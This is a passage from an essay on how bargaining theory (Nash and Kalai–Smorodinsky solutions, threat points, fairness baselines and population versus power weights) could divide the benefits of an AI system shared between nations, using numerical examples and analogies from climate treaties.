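| Egalitarian | 56.7 | 70 | 56.7 |
| Nash | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 65 | 65 | 58.75 |

B's negotiator can reasonably object to Nash's answer. Before the ceiling, both sides gave up half of the most they could have hoped for. With the ceiling in place, x = 65 gives A 83% of that maximum and B only 50%. One could argue that a fair compromise should require similar sacrifices from both sides.

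A's negotiator can reply that neither nation would have signed a treaty giving A 80 or 90 units, so B lost nothing when those options were removed. If hopes count, each government also has a reason to inflate them. A would insist that it had a use for every unit, and the treaty would depend partly on claims about objectives that the AI will never pursue. Nash's rule is less exposed to such exaggeration, because a false claim about A's use of its 90th unit doesn't move the solution from 65.

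But independence has an awkward consequence of its own. Suppose the feasible set runs from a gain of 50 for B alone to a gain of 100 for A alone, with a corner between them where A gains 75 and B gains 37.5. Nash's rule picks the corner. Now engineers improve the system so that it can do more for B at any given gain to A, and B can gain 35 even when A gains its full 100. Nash's rule now picks that point, so B's gain falls from 37.5 to 35. Because the improvement leaves B worse off, B's government would have a reason to oppose it or keep quiet about how to achieve it.

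Kalai and Smorodinsky ruled this out by replacing independence with monotonicity, which requires that a party's share of the bargain not shrink when its prospects improve at every level of the other's utility. In the same case, their rule would raise B's gain from 37.5 to about 38.5. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity while keeping the other three axioms. The egalitarian solution satisfies both by giving up scale invariance.

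Monotonicity seems the more valuable of the two properties for two nations sharing a technology that keeps improving, because a treaty that gives one partner a reason to fear progress could be hard to sustain. Exaggerated claims about what a nation could gain are also a problem, but auditors could at least test a nation's claim that it can use 90 units.

The case for Nash's rule gets stronger with more than two parties. Treutlein favours it partly because the independence axiom can be replaced by one called multilateral stability. This axiom requires that if some signatories' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, the rest end up with the same payoffs as before. That would be useful in a treaty with twenty members, any few of which might try to reopen their part. Treutlein finds the axioms behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for many parties more contrived.

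Treutlein also gives an example that fits nations well. Two of three parties want the same thing, and the three must divide one unit of benefit between that shared goal and the third party's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the unit in half, as if the two allies were a single party, while Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal. Treutlein considers this an advantage of Nash's rule, but it also means that a bloc gets more if it signs as two states than as one.

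### What people choose as a compromise

People defend axioms by appealing to intuition, which researchers can test. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to advise an imaginary local health department. In each question, participants read about three groups of 33 people and three proposals, then chose the proposal they considered "the best compromise". The proposals' benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives.

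In one question, a proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger total, $203 against $153, but the second has a much larger product, about 133,000 against 10,000. A third proposal, worth $51, $1 and $1, had a smaller total and a smaller product than either. The main test used 18 questions on which choosing by total and choosing by product gave different answers, with each benefit in turn.

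The researchers worried that long lists of numbers would overwhelm people, so some participants saw charts. One type showed each proposal as an area, corresponding to the sum, and the other as a volume, corresponding to the product. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers on questions where the rules disagreed and 132 on control questions where they agreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the third option | Chose the shared best option when the rules agreed |
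|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Guessing would put each figure near 33%. The preference for the product was strongest among people who saw only the area chart, which should have pushed them towards the sum, so the charts probably did not create the preference. The results without charts are harder to interpret. Participants chose an option that was best under both rules in only 42% of those answers, so many may not have taken in the numbers.

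The findings do not show that people multiply the benefits, and Moore and colleagues don't suggest that they do. The researchers also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and at some settings of the penalty the two rules agreed on every scenario. People may simply dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. But when the product disagreed with a rule that maximises the smallest benefit, people preferred the product, so they were not just favouring the worst-off group.

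The sample was also narrow. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed a qualifying test on reading charts, and all of them lived in the United States. They were judging a dispute in which they had no stake, and the word "compromise" may have made them less likely to choose the largest total. The groups in the dispute were the same size and had equal fallbacks, so the experiment provides no evidence that people would accept one side getting more because its fallback is stronger. In the two-nation example, A gets 15 of its 65 units for that reason, since Nash's rule would give each nation 50 if both fallbacks were zero.

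Moore and colleagues also checked how often the rules give different results in existing data, including the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. In the survey data, they compared five countries at a time, weighting each by population, and the product and the sum produced different priorities in 89 of 12,600 cases. For Italy, Colombia, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Slovenia, the sum ranked saving more lives first, while the product ranked saving humans over animals first. The rate was probably low because the countries' scores were so similar. The rules would differ more often for governments with sharply opposed aims.

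The team gave the same questions to language models from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 chose the product's option in 60 to 67 of 72 cases and never chose the sum's, but it often missed the best option when the rules agreed on it. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) also uses the product, to score algorithms that search for compromises, because an average can hide a large sacrifice by one party.

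### Agreement and need

Nash's rule sets each party's utility at the disagreement point to zero, so the product it maximizes depends only on gains. If B's fallback of 10 means famine, the rule still gives B 25 points and A 50, just as it would if 10 meant comfort. Many people would think an AI able to end a famine should put that ahead of further gains for a rich country.

Need can even weaken a nation's position. Suppose B's first units above its fallback matter far more to it than later ones, so that its gain is the square root of the extra units it receives, while A's gains stay proportional to its capacity. Nash's rule then gives B about 17 of the 50 units that cooperation adds, instead of 25. A gets the larger share because B is so eager to secure the first units that it will not risk the talks failing to get more.

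The usual reply is that the rule models what parties would agree to, not what would do the most good. Nash asked what rational parties could expect from each other, and a party that would do well without a deal can expect more. Concern for others can still enter through the utilities. If A's citizens care about hunger in B, feeding people there raises A's utility too, and the bargain will reflect that. But B's hungry people benefit only to the extent that A's citizens care about them or B's government bargains for them.

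This is a good defence of the rule as a forecast. The defence is weaker when governments write the rule into an AI's objective, because they are then choosing what the system will do, and because Nash himself described his solution as a fair bargain as well as a rational one. They also don't have to choose x = 65 to reach agreement. A does better than it would alone at any x above 40, so it could give up almost 25 of its 65 units to relieve hunger in B and still have a reason to sign.

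## Whose fallback should count if there is no agreement?

In the two-nation example, Nash's rule gives A a utility of 130 and B 35 because their fallbacks are 80 and 10. If both fallbacks were zero, A would get 100 and B 50. If both were 10, A would get 95 and B 52.5. The AI and the nations' wishes are the same in all three cases, so the choice of fallbacks alone can change A's utility by up to 35 points.

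For this example, the rule reduces to two formulas:

A's utility = 100 + half of A's fallback − B's fallback

B's utility = 50 + half of B's fallback − a quarter of A's fallback

Each extra point on A's fallback gives A half a point more from the treaty and B a quarter of a point less. Two governments could quickly accept Nash's rule and then argue for years about which numbers to put into it.

Giving both nations the same fallback number doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A fallback of 10 each would produce a different bargain if B's officials had tripled all their numbers. Zero is safer in this example because for each nation it means an AI that does nothing for it.

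### What would happen without a deal

The obvious candidate for the fallback is a forecast of what each nation would get if the talks failed. Governments will compare any proposed deal with that forecast, whichever fallback theorists recommend.

Even a perfect forecaster would need to know which kind of failure to predict. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky distinguished what the parties get while they are still arguing from what they get if one of them leaves for good. When the losses from delay push the parties to settle, the rule should subtract what they get during the argument. The option of leaving then only sets a minimum for each party's share.

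Suppose A and B freeze their separate projects during the talks and get nothing in the meantime, but either can leave and build alone, which would give A 80 or B 10. Nash's rule then starts from zero for both and gives A 100 and B 50. Both do better than they would by leaving, so A's 80 has no effect on the result. If A could get 120 alone, B would have to give A 120, but no more. Compared with the original 65–35 split, the freeze moves 15 units of capacity to B, which A's government would presumably consider before agreeing to the freeze.

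Using a forecast also rewards preparation. If A raises its fallback from 80 to 100 before the talks, its utility under the treaty rises from 130 to 140 and B's falls from 35 to 30. The extra work is worthwhile for A if it takes away less than 10 points of utility, even if A never uses the system it builds. B has a similar incentive, so both may race harder to enter the talks with a better fallback. In reality, each fallback would also be uncertain, because it would depend on who wins that race.

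### The best threats each side can make

A can also improve its terms by lowering B's fallback. Suppose A announces that if the talks fail, it will cut B off from its chips and cloud services. This would lower B's fallback from 10 to 0, but A would lose 10 points in trade, which would lower its own fallback to 70. Under Nash's rule, the threat alone raises A's payoff by five points, to 135, and leaves B with 32.5.

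Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats like this. In his model, each party commits to a threat, knowing what bargain will follow from each pair of threats. A party therefore picks the threat that most improves its terms, even if it would hate to carry it out. Nash saw that a threat only works if something compels the party to carry it out, since otherwise the other side would have little reason to believe it.

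In the example, A gains from making a threat if carrying it out would make B lose more than half as many points as A. B gains from making a threat if carrying it out would make A lose more than twice as many points as B. Suppose B can answer the embargo by withholding minerals that A's data centres need, so that A would lose 30 points and B would lose 5. With both threats in place, the fallbacks are 40 for A and −5 for B. B's fallback is negative because a conflict would be worse for B than a shared AI that ignored B. The bargain then gives A 125 points and B 37.5. A would have done better if neither side could threaten, but since B can, A does better by threatening than by holding back.

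Such a contest doesn't always settle on one definite pair of threats. Tesfatsion (1975), in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions*, worked out conditions under which it does.

With more than two nations, some of them can also threaten to go ahead without the rest. Suppose three nations can share 90 points and each would get nothing alone, so Nash's rule gives them 30 each. Then suppose two of them could build an AI together worth 35 points to each. If 35 counted as the fallback for each of these two, only 20 points would be left to divide as gains, and the third nation would get less than seven. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a milder rule from a set of axioms. Under this rule, the pair's threat limits which deals are possible, but it is not subtracted from the payoffs. The two nations then get 35 each and the third gets 20. If the pair could get only 25 each by themselves, all three nations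 would still get 30.

### Is a bargain from unequal threats fair?

Sen thought that bargaining solutions could predict what people would agree to but were a poor guide to what they should get. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he gave the example of workers in a time of unemployment who accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Their agreement is rational, and Nash's rule may predict it, but that doesn't make the wages good.

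The philosopher John Rawls had a similar complaint about an early attempt to use game theory in ethics. In 1955 Richard Braithwaite considered two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall and must divide the evenings for practice. The trumpeter would rather they both play at once than neither play, while the pianist prefers silence to the noise. The trumpeter can therefore threaten to play every night, and Braithwaite's solution gave him well over half the evenings. Rawls replied that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

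Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement has to remove the bargaining advantages that arise as history gives some people more power and wealth than others. Rawls thought this especially important for principles that will govern a society's basic institutions from now on. He was writing about citizens of one society and had a separate theory for relations between states. But the reasoning carries over to a treaty that would fix the objective of a powerful AI for decades, because a lead of a year or two at signing could shape everything afterwards.

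### Baselines without coercion

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, so he had to address the parties' fallbacks. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he allowed them to be unequal but ruled out advantages that come from coercion. He adapted a proviso from John Locke, under which nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. Under this rule, a nation's fallback can include whatever its own scientists and factories would produce, but not what it gains by harming the other side.

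Suppose A's conduct is responsible for 20 points of B's weakness, perhaps through cyberattacks on B's laboratories or the danger from A's hurried military AI. Adding these points back raises B's fallback from 10 to 30. If A's stays at 80, Nash's rule gives A 110 and B 45. (Gauthier preferred a rule of his own. For two parties it matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and it would give the same numbers here.)

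A powerful nation might wonder why it should accept this baseline. Gauthier answered with a story about slaveholders who realise how much they spend on guards and overseers. They offer to free the slaves in return for continued service on better terms, and both groups expect to gain. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because only the fear of a return to slavery made the terms attractive. An agreement that rests on coercion may need continued coercion to hold. This gives A a reason to accept the baseline, though if A is strong enough, it might decide to keep using coercion instead.

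The proviso is also hard to apply to countries that have dealt with each other for generations. Without A, B would have avoided A's cyberattacks but also gone without A's published research and customers. Two honest historians could easily differ by more than 20 points on how well off B would have been.

### Equal standing or a guaranteed minimum

Negotiators could ignore present strength and treat both fallbacks as zero, which gives A 100 and B 50 in the example. Rawls similarly judged unequal arrangements against an equal division. Supporters of this approach for AI might say that a lead in chips is largely luck, or that citizens of a weak state have the same stake in the future as anyone else.

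In a lecture on the Don Dunstan Foundation website (2018), Martha Nussbaum doubts that any bargain for mutual advantage between nations can give an adequate account of global justice. Theories of this kind assume that the parties are in roughly similar positions, which nations are not. She would start from what every human being needs for a decent life and treat those things as entitlements. A country with nothing to offer the others would then still have a claim on them.

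A treaty can use such a minimum in two ways. Suppose B's people need 40 points to meet their basic needs. The treaty could keep the forecast fallbacks of 80 and 10 but rule out any outcome that gives B less than 40. A then gets 120 and B gets 40. Or it could make 40 B's fallback and count gains from there, which gives A 100 and B 50. The first method meets B's basic needs but leaves nearly everything else to A's bargaining power. The second also gives B half of whatever capacity remains after both fallbacks.

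### The reply from stability

Binmore objects to baselines that nobody can enforce. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, published in two volumes in the 1990s, he argued that a society's rules survive only if people do best by following them when others do the same. No outside power can hold people to a deal they would have made under ideal conditions, so reform has to start from the parties' actual situation. In his account, the balance of power determines which arrangements could be stable. There are many of these, and people use fairness to choose among them.

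States fit this description better than most citizens do, because no world government can make A accept a fallback of zero. But A will sign any treaty that gives it more than it would really get without one, including many that use a different fallback to divide the gains.

| Fallbacks the treaty uses | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat by A only | 70 | 0 | 135 | 32.5 |
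| Forecast | 80 | 10 | 130 | 35 |
| Threats by both | 40 | −5 | 125 | 37.5 |
| Forecast without the harm A does to B | 80 | 30 | 110 | 45 |
| Minimum of 40 for B | 80 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| Zero for both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Ten for both | 10 | 10 | 95 | 52.5 |

Even the last row leaves A 15 points better off than it would be alone. The need for A's consent rules out only baselines that leave A with less than 80, such as a fallback of 0 for A and 30 for B, which would give A 70. Feasibility is thus a strong argument for checking every proposal against the forecast, but a weaker one for measuring gains from the forecast. A could still hold out for 130. Whether powerful states do this or settle for a treaty that merely improves on having none is an empirical question, and the most detailed argument about it comes from climate negotiations.

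### Must the vulnerable pay the powerful?

In *International Paretianism* (2013), the University of Chicago law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach defend the principle that a treaty should leave no state that joins it worse off than it would otherwise be. They had introduced the idea in their book *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They concede that it rules out nearly every major proposal for a climate treaty. Under the principle, each state judges its own interests, which may include moral aims, although they think history suggests that states care mainly about wealth and security.

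Posner and Weisbach present the principle as a test of what is feasible and do not claim that it is fair. One critic accused them of assuming that the status quo is legitimate. They answered that they assume only that it will continue unless states agree to change it.

The evidence that states avoid treaties requiring large sacrifices comes from the treaties they have signed. The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, after concluding that cutting the harmful chemicals would serve its interests even if it acted alone. Human rights treaties, an apparent exception, also fit the claim. Liberal democracies mostly did not have to change their practices and opted out of clauses that would have made them do so. Authoritarian governments joined for rewards or under pressure, then mostly ignored the terms. We can't infer from this record how states would respond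 to a danger or benefit much larger than any that past treaties dealt with.

The philosopher Simon Caney replied that if voters would punish a government for joining a fair but costly treaty, they have a duty not to do so. Posner pointed out in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice* that voters don't recognise this duty, so the negotiators' position doesn't change.

The principle doesn't specify how to divide the gains from a treaty. Posner and Weisbach admit that if states are self-interested enough to need the principle, they may also take as much of the gain as they can, leaving no room for fairness. Posner and Weisbach don't know whether states would do this. Voters might punish a government for a treaty that makes them poorer but forgive it for a treaty that makes them richer by less than it could have, which would give well-meaning leaders some freedom to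 divide the gains fairly. In the two-nation example, this freedom accounts for the whole difference between 130 and 80 for A.

They also warn poor countries against asking for too much. A treaty produces a limited surplus, while the compensation people feel they deserve for past wrongs has no obvious limit. If India's voters insisted on more than the whole surplus, there would be no treaty and India would suffer the warming.

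The most notorious implication is that countries with less to gain from a treaty might have to be paid to join. Posner and Weisbach doubt that the United States would accept a treaty that brought it $50 billion in climate benefits at a cost of $150 billion. Someone would have to cover the $100 billion difference, and the states with the most to gain are often poor and exposed to floods or drought. Kelleher's review of their book, *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, quotes their remark that an economically optimal agreement might need "side payments to rich countries like the United States", with the money coming from poor and exposed countries such as Bangladesh.

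Kelleher objects to the word "optimal" here. The calculation measures harm by what people would pay to avoid it, and people in Bangladesh can't pay much. If economists measured the harm in years of healthy life instead, he thinks an optimal treaty couldn't realistically leave every party at least as well off as it is now.

Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, calls payments from poor to rich massively unjust and adds that they wouldn't work. Until nearly 2100, every region in Nordhaus's RICE model has lower output under the best worldwide carbon tax than under no policy, and the benefits come later. Poor countries would be worse off in the coming decades even before they paid anyone, so no redistribution of present output could make every nation better off.

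Countries could instead pass the cost to future generations, who will probably be richer and will benefit most from a cooler planet. The philosopher John Broome has proposed this as a way to get a treaty without sacrifice, although he thinks it unjust, because "receivers in effect bribe emitters not to harm them." But Budolfson notes that if such transfers are possible, almost every rich country can compensate its present citizens at the expense of its own future ones. It then does not need money from Bangladesh. Russia and Canada may be exceptions, since they might lose little from warming.

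Budolfson objects more generally that a nation's interests depend on what other nations do. If the members of a climate treaty put tariffs on goods from countries that refuse to join, staying out becomes expensive, and a self-interested government may sign a treaty it would otherwise have rejected. Nordhaus and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have proposed similar measures. Such tariffs might also deter states from refusing a reasonable offer in the hope of extracting a larger one.

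Like A's chip embargo, these tariffs work by lowering the fallback of whoever stays out. Anyone who likes the tariffs but dislikes the embargo needs a way to tell acceptable threats from unacceptable ones. Under Gauthier's proviso, the tariffs are acceptable because they respond to a harm the target is doing to others, while the embargo is not, because it punishes B for wanting better terms. This distinction helps, but a government that imposes an embargo will usually say it is responding to a harm too.

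Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*, argues that fairness makes a treaty more feasible. Posner and Weisbach's test, International Paretianism, lets states judge their own interests, and many people judge a treaty partly by whether it is just. She also thinks a proposal that others would accept only under pressure or through misunderstanding is a poor basis for a binding obligation. Her alternative builds on Rawls's theory of relations between peoples and adds a principle for sharing the costs fairly. She thinks such a treaty would pass Posner and Weisbach's test more easily than one that simply maximised welfare. Her conclusion depends on whether voters in rich countries share her sense of justice, which Posner and Weisbach doubt.

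Other critics attack the test itself. Steele's *Pareto improvements and Feasible Climate Solutions* challenges its assumptions about what "feasible" means, and Gardiner would drop short-term economic self-interest as a constraint. In 2021 Weisbach conceded that calling the principle "Paretianism" had been a mistake. Economists use the word for changes that make no person worse off, but he and Posner meant what a nation would do, and a government can sign a treaty that is terrible for many of its citizens. Weisbach kept the constraint and rejected the charge that he ignored ethics, saying that he and Posner had looked for feasible policies that also met nations' moral obligations.

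The concession also matters for a shared AI. A and B are governments, and B's rulers decide that its fallback is worth 10. A treaty that raises this number to 35 might mostly benefit the rulers.

### Who had the right to begin with?

Lawyers would approach the baseline by asking what each party was entitled to do before the talks began. Suppose a factory earns $60,000 from a process that pollutes a river and costs a fishing village $100,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the village can pay it something between those amounts to stop. If the village has a right to clean water, the factory has to stop and gets nothing. The river ends up clean either way, but the right determines who pays, so the village is at least $60,000 better off in the second case. The economist Ronald Coase famously argued that, when bargaining is easy and rights are clear, the parties will reach an efficient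 outcome whoever holds the right.

Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, derive two sets of welfare weights for climate models. One set is based on a right to pollute, so those who benefit from emissions cuts pay for them. The other is based on a right to be free of pollution, so the polluters pay. Both lead to Pareto optimal outcomes, which differ only in who bears the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. Countries prefer one system or the other depending on their circumstances.

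The usual Negishi weights reflect a mixture of the two rights. They are meant to keep climate policy separate from global inequality, but Lang and colleagues show that this separation does not single out one efficient outcome, because warming and the policies against it create their own winners and losers. Under these weights, no money changes hands between regions. Emitters pay for their own cuts, as if the victims had a right to clean air, while the victims bear the remaining damage, as if the emitters had a right to cause it. Under either right alone, countries would pay each other, and Lang and colleagues suggest that these payments could define what rich countries owe for emissions cuts abroad and for "loss and damage", the diplomatic term for harm that can no longer be avoided.

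If countries can make the necessary payments, rights affect only how costs are divided. When governments limit those payments, the payments can also change how much the world cuts emissions. *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024) models the $100 billion a year that rich countries have promised to poorer ones, weighting everyone equally and allowing no other transfers. In the model, spending this money on extra emissions cuts in developing countries raised the best worldwide carbon price for 2025 from $29 to $54 a ton.

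Governments have not agreed on comparable rights for AI. If A is entitled to build any system it likes, B has to live with the danger or offer A something to slow down. If B is entitled not to face that danger, A owes it compensation. Suppose A must compensate B for 20 points of harm and loses 20 points by doing so. The fallbacks are then 60 and 30, and Nash's rule gives A 100 and B 50 instead of 130 and 35. B's diplomats might therefore gain more from a general principle about dangerous AI, agreed years earlier, than from skilful bargaining over the shared system.

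### When threats are carried out

In Nash's model the parties always reach agreement, so nobody ever carries out a threat. Real negotiators sometimes misjudge each other and end up carrying out their threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers this problem in a distant future where groups with different moral views trade with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about trade, since groups that want different things can often both get most of what they want, but threats are their main reason for doubt.

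They imagine Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In ordinary trade, he can always decline and be no worse off.

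How much threats matter depends partly on one's ethics. Many people think that terrible suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, and creating misery may also take fewer resources than creating anything good enough to make up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on such views, most of the value of the future could disappear even if people spent only a small fraction of their resources carrying out threats. Decent people may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the issue in depth, and that others avoid publishing on it because explaining such threats could encourage people to make them.

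In the two-nation example, A gets five extra points by threatening an embargo if the talks succeed, and loses ten if they fail. If the threat doesn't affect the chance of failure, A gains on average as long as that chance is below one in three. A government could therefore rationally make the threat while expecting a serious risk of having to carry it out. If both nations make threats and the talks fail, they end up with 40 and −5 instead of 80 and 10.

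One proposed defence against blackmail, which Tobias Baumann set out in 2018, is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Its designers would make it care about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of a metal sphere of a particular size, as much as it cares about preventing real harm. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody would suffer if the talks broke down. But the blackmailer would have to believe that the AI cared about spheres, and the designers would have to make sure that the AI did not give in more easily than before.

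The nations could also agree in advance not to make such threats, or to ignore them when setting the fallbacks. Forethought is unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and the example suggests why. If only A can threaten, a ban leaves A five points worse off when the talks succeed. If both can, the ban helps A but leaves B 2.5 points worse off when the talks succeed. B would still gain from the ban on average if it thought the talks had more than a one-in-seven chance of failing.

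## Who are the parties, and should population or power set their weight?

Population does not affect the outcome under Nash's rule. If A had 100 million citizens and B had 400 million, A would still get a utility of 130 and B 35. A welfare sum that counted every person equally would give B's side four times the weight of A's. The two methods can disagree even about a case as simple as two polluting factories, because a bargain among states counts governments rather than people.

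Posner (2006), in *International Law*, imagines two factories, one on each side of a border. The one in state X earns its owner 50 and does 100 of damage to someone in state Y. The one in Y also earns its owner 50 but does only 10 of damage to someone in X. A single government responsible for everybody would close the first factory and leave the second open. If X and Y are separate states, X will reject a treaty that does the same, because it would lose 50 and gain nothing. Y would gain 100, so it could pay X between 50 and 100 to sign. Posner observes that states rarely make such payments, probably because a state that expects to be paid has a reason to build more factories near the border.

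The requirement that a policy leave every state better off thus rules out many policies that would do far more good than harm. Posner and Weisbach later applied this requirement to climate treaties.

### Equal shares, population or power

Negotiators can bring population or power into Nash's rule by dropping the symmetry axiom and giving the parties unequal weights. Anbarci and Sun credit this idea to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to the power of its weight and maximises the product:

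(A's gain)^w × (B's gain)^(1 − w),

where w is A's weight, between 0 and 1. With more parties, each gain has its own exponent and the exponents add up to 1, as in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015). Equal weights give the same outcome as Nash's original rule.

In the two-nation example, A needs 40 units of capacity to match its fallback and B needs 10. The weights divide the other 50 units, so A gets x = 40 + 50w, where w is A's weight. If w is 0.8, a 1% change in A's gain counts four times as much as a 1% change in B's, and A gets 40 of those 50 units. Suppose A has a fifth of the two nations' population but supplies four-fifths of the project's chips and money.

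| Basis for the weights | A's weight | Best x | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| One state, one share | 0.5 | 65 | 130 | 35 |
| Contribution | 0.8 | 80 | 160 | 20 |

Supporters of equal weights can point out that the 50 extra units exist only if both nations sign, so B's refusal destroys all of them, however small or poor B is. This argument is weaker when there are many states, because a project may not need every signature. Equal weights also give people in small countries far more influence than people in large ones. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a project whose AI makes it so powerful that it becomes a world government in practice. They calculate that with one vote per country, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the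 United States.

Weights based on population avoid this, and they fit the belief that people shouldn't count for less because they have more compatriots. But a government could then gain influence by adding citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar expect advanced AI to allow very rapid population growth, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot carers, so they would fix each country's voting weight at the start. They admit that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations change.

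Weights based on contribution give states a reason to contribute, and may be the only weights the largest contributors will accept. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that compromises inevitably reflect power, whatever people think about fairness. The parties would still have to decide when to measure power. Tomasik says he would not settle early for small concessions on behalf of a movement he expects to grow. A country with a fast-growing economy could likewise prefer to wait, which would delay the treaty.

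A state's bargaining power can also differ from its share of the votes. Suppose three states have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51. The states can join the side in favour one at a time in six possible orders. The first state's votes turn defeat into victory in four of these orders, and each of the other states' votes do so in one. A state's share of these orders is its Shapley–Shubik index, which is therefore the same for the state with 49 votes as for the state with one. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, modelled committees that seek consensus under a voting rule, and found that the index measures members' bargaining power in certain limiting cases.

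### Counting power twice

A's chips and laboratories already count in the bargain, because they are why its fallback is 80. If the treaty also gives A a weight of 0.8 for owning them, they count twice, and A's share rises from 65 units to 80.

Tomasik's main example shows the overlap more clearly. Two factions are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most of their habitat. Each faction values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a faction with a 50% chance of winning has a fallback of 50.

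Both sides can do better by compromising, because the welfarists could begin with the animals that ecologists care about least, such as insects. In Tomasik's illustration, if the welfarists get a utility of u, the ecologists can get up to 100 − u²/100. When each side has an equal chance of winning, Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks are 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and Tomasik puts the solution at about 34 and 88. The stronger side gets more even though both sides have the same weight in the product that Nash's rule maximizes.

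Setting both fallbacks to zero and giving the ecologists a weight of 0.8 would lead to almost exactly the same compromise. But using unequal fallbacks and unequal weights together would count the ecologists' better odds twice, and the welfarists would get only about 26 and the ecologists 93.

Using both a fallback and a weight can still make sense if they measure different things. A fallback describes what happens if the talks fail, while a weight could reflect a party's patience or how often it gets to make an offer. A government that asks for a higher weight as well as credit for its fallback should therefore be able to name a separate advantage to justify each.

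### When states split or join blocs

Suppose B breaks up into two states that want exactly what B wanted, and each has a fallback of 10. Nash's rule now multiplies three gains, (2x − 80) × (90 − x) × (90 − x), and the x that maximizes the product falls from 65 to about 56.7. A's utility drops from 130 to 113.3, while each new state gets 43.3 instead of the 35 B would have had.

Splitting B in two has the same effect as raising its weight from a half to two-thirds. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved the general result that the weighted solutions are exactly the ones Nash's symmetric rule produces when there are several copies of a party. For instance, giving A a weight of 0.8 is equivalent to having four copies of A bargain with one B. Deciding which states count as separate parties therefore also means choosing weights.

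Kalai's result is also an argument for population weights. If all 500 million citizens of A and B were parties to the treaty, and each had the same utilities and fallback as their government, Nash's original rule would give A's side a weight of 0.2 and B's side 0.8.

If each state has an equal weight, regions have a reason to become independent. Posner counts roughly 80 states in 1950 and 190 in 2006. He suspects that international law encourages the increase, because small countries can get through treaties what they once got by belonging to large ones. Weights based on population or contribution would not add to the incentive to become independent. If B's two halves had to share its population weight of 0.8, x would stay at 50.

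The same arithmetic can penalise states for joining together. In the earlier example, three nations get 30 points each under Nash's rule. If two of them bargain as one party, and any refusal would leave all three with nothing, their bloc gets 45 points, or 22.5 each, and the third nation gets 45. This is Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox, in which a party can do worse as a member of a group than on its own.

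Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses one explanation for the paradox, that a bloc's members exchange several "rights to talk" for a single one. In the paper's model, this right is the chance to make a proposal, and the paradox disappears if a bloc with twice as many members gets to propose twice as often. In one three-player case, two players get 1.135 points each if they bargain separately and 1.125 each as an ordinary bloc. If they form a bloc but keep both rights to talk, they get 1.167 each.

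The paradox also requires that the bloc can't achieve anything extra by itself. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, show that forming a coalition never benefits its members when a deal needs everyone, but can otherwise. In the case above, the two allies could produce only 2 points together without the third player. If they could produce 2.5, an ordinary bloc would raise each ally's payoff from about 1.22 to 1.25.

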